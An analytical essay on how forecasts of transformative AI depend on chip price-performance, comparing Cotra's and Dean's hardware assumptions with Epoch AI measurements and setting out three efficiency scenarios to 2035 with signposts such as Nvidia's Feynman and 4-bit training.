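Several well-known forecasts of advanced AI depend on how fast chips improve. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how many operations it might take to train a transformative model. Cotra forecast that such a model would arrive when a developer could afford that many operations. The forecast assumed that operations per dollar would double every 2.5 years and level off after about a millionfold improvement.

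Cotra's forecast of 32 percent growth a year was too slow. At that rate, a dollar buys 4 times as many operations after five years, compared with 7.3 times as many at the 49 percent a year that Epoch AI has measured since 2023. The comparison is a little unfair to Cotra, since part of the difference comes from shorter number formats. A later Epoch AI model keeps the same structure as Cotra's and lets users set investment, hardware price-performance, algorithmic progress and the compute requirement.

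The scenario *AI 2027* has a more detailed hardware forecast, *Compute Forecast*, in which Dean (2025) expected the world's AI computing power to grow 2.25-fold a year and reach the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. Dean attributed a factor of 1.35 in this annual growth to better chips and 1.65 to greater production. Dean measured chips by performance per unit of area, not per dollar, because the forecast treated packaging and memory supply as the main constraints. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* argues that the peak speed of each chip is the measure that matters if AI companies are short of time and not of money.

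Dean's forecast has done fairly well:

- Dean expected Rubin to perform 6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16 bits, six times the H100's rate. Nvidia delivered 4 × 10¹⁵. At 8 bits, however, Rubin is 8.75 times as fast as the H100.
- The forecast for the end of 2025 was 18 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports a total of over 15 million in early January.
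- Total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. If it keeps that pace from 15 million, it will pass 160 million by the end of 2027. At Dean's rate it would reach 76 million.

The table shows how much forecast dates depend on chip progress. It assumes a milestone that requires a fixed amount of effective compute and is ten years away on present assumptions. It then halves or doubles the logarithmic growth rate of operations per dollar, so 49 percent a year becomes 22 or 122 percent. The second row sets spending growth to zero. The third uses growth rates close to Cotra's, with spending doubling every two years and better algorithms halving the compute required every 2.5 years.

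| Assumptions | Chip progress halved | Chip progress doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Recent trends (spending 3.5×, chips 1.49×, algorithms 6× a year) | 10.6 years | 9.0 years |
| Same, with flat spending | 11.0 years | 8.5 years |
| Rates close to Cotra's | 11.8 years | 7.6 years |

Chips matter more in the older forecast because the other factors in it change more slowly. The table somewhat understates the importance of chips because it leaves out the effect of compute on algorithmic research.

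Chip progress matters even less for a date as near as the one in *AI 2027*. If chips improved half as fast from March 2025 onward, the world would have about 66 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 instead of 100 million. By the formula that relates training compute to capability, this would delay progress by about a month and a half. In forecasts like these, an error in chip progress shifts the date less than uncertainty about algorithms or about how much compute the milestone needs.

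### Three scenarios to 2035

The scenarios below run for nine years from 2026. The rates are assumptions, chosen to match the evidence on transistors, recent AI chips and experimental devices.

| Scenario | Operations per joule, yearly | By 2035 | Operations per dollar, yearly | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 15% | × 3.5 | 20% | × 5.2 |
| Present trend | 40% | × 21 | 49% | × 36 |
| New kind of device | 60% | × 69 | 60% | × 69 |

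In the slowdown scenario, number formats stop shrinking at 4 bits, designers have no long-format circuits left to convert to shorter formats, and most of the remaining gain in efficiency comes from transistors. TSMC's roadmap implies that better transistors would raise efficiency by 7 to 18 percent a year. Price-performance improves slightly faster because competition cuts Nvidia's margin, though rising wafer prices offset part of that benefit.

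Efficiency must rise 21-fold for the present trend to continue. If voltages and wires follow industry roadmaps, that would use up all the room for improvement in conventional chips. Designers would need to lower voltages, shorten wires through stacking, or develop useful formats below 4 bits. Price-performance can stay on trend more easily because lower margins can also improve it. It is quite possible for operations per dollar to follow the second row while operations per joule fall towards the first.

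The third scenario needs a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency beyond the trend. If that came from 0.3-volt transistors, their saving in switching energy would have to apply to 85 percent of the energy a chip uses. This scenario is the least likely of the three by 2035. Development usually takes five to seven years, so a manufacturer would have to begin by about 2029, and so far such transistors have been made only as individual devices in laboratories.

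Nvidia's Feynman, due about two years after Rubin, will be an early test of the first two scenarios. In the same number format, it should perform about twice as many operations per joule as Rubin if the present trend continues, and about 1.3 times as many if progress slows. A single generation can be misleading, as Blackwell was, so the test should include the chip after Feynman. Progress would also appear to be slowing if imec's next roadmap delayed A10 beyond 2031, or if developers were still training their largest models in 8 bits in 2028. The present trend would be more likely to continue if a large model were trained in 4 bits without loss of quality, or if memory's energy per bit fell along with the energy used for arithmetic.

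The third scenario would look more likely if a complete processor with both n-type and p-type devices ran well below 0.5 volts at a useful speed, and a manufacturer then set a production date and ordered the tools to make it. If none of this has happened by 2030, a new device will come too late to do much of the world's AI computing in 2035. Better chips from Nvidia would be little evidence either way.
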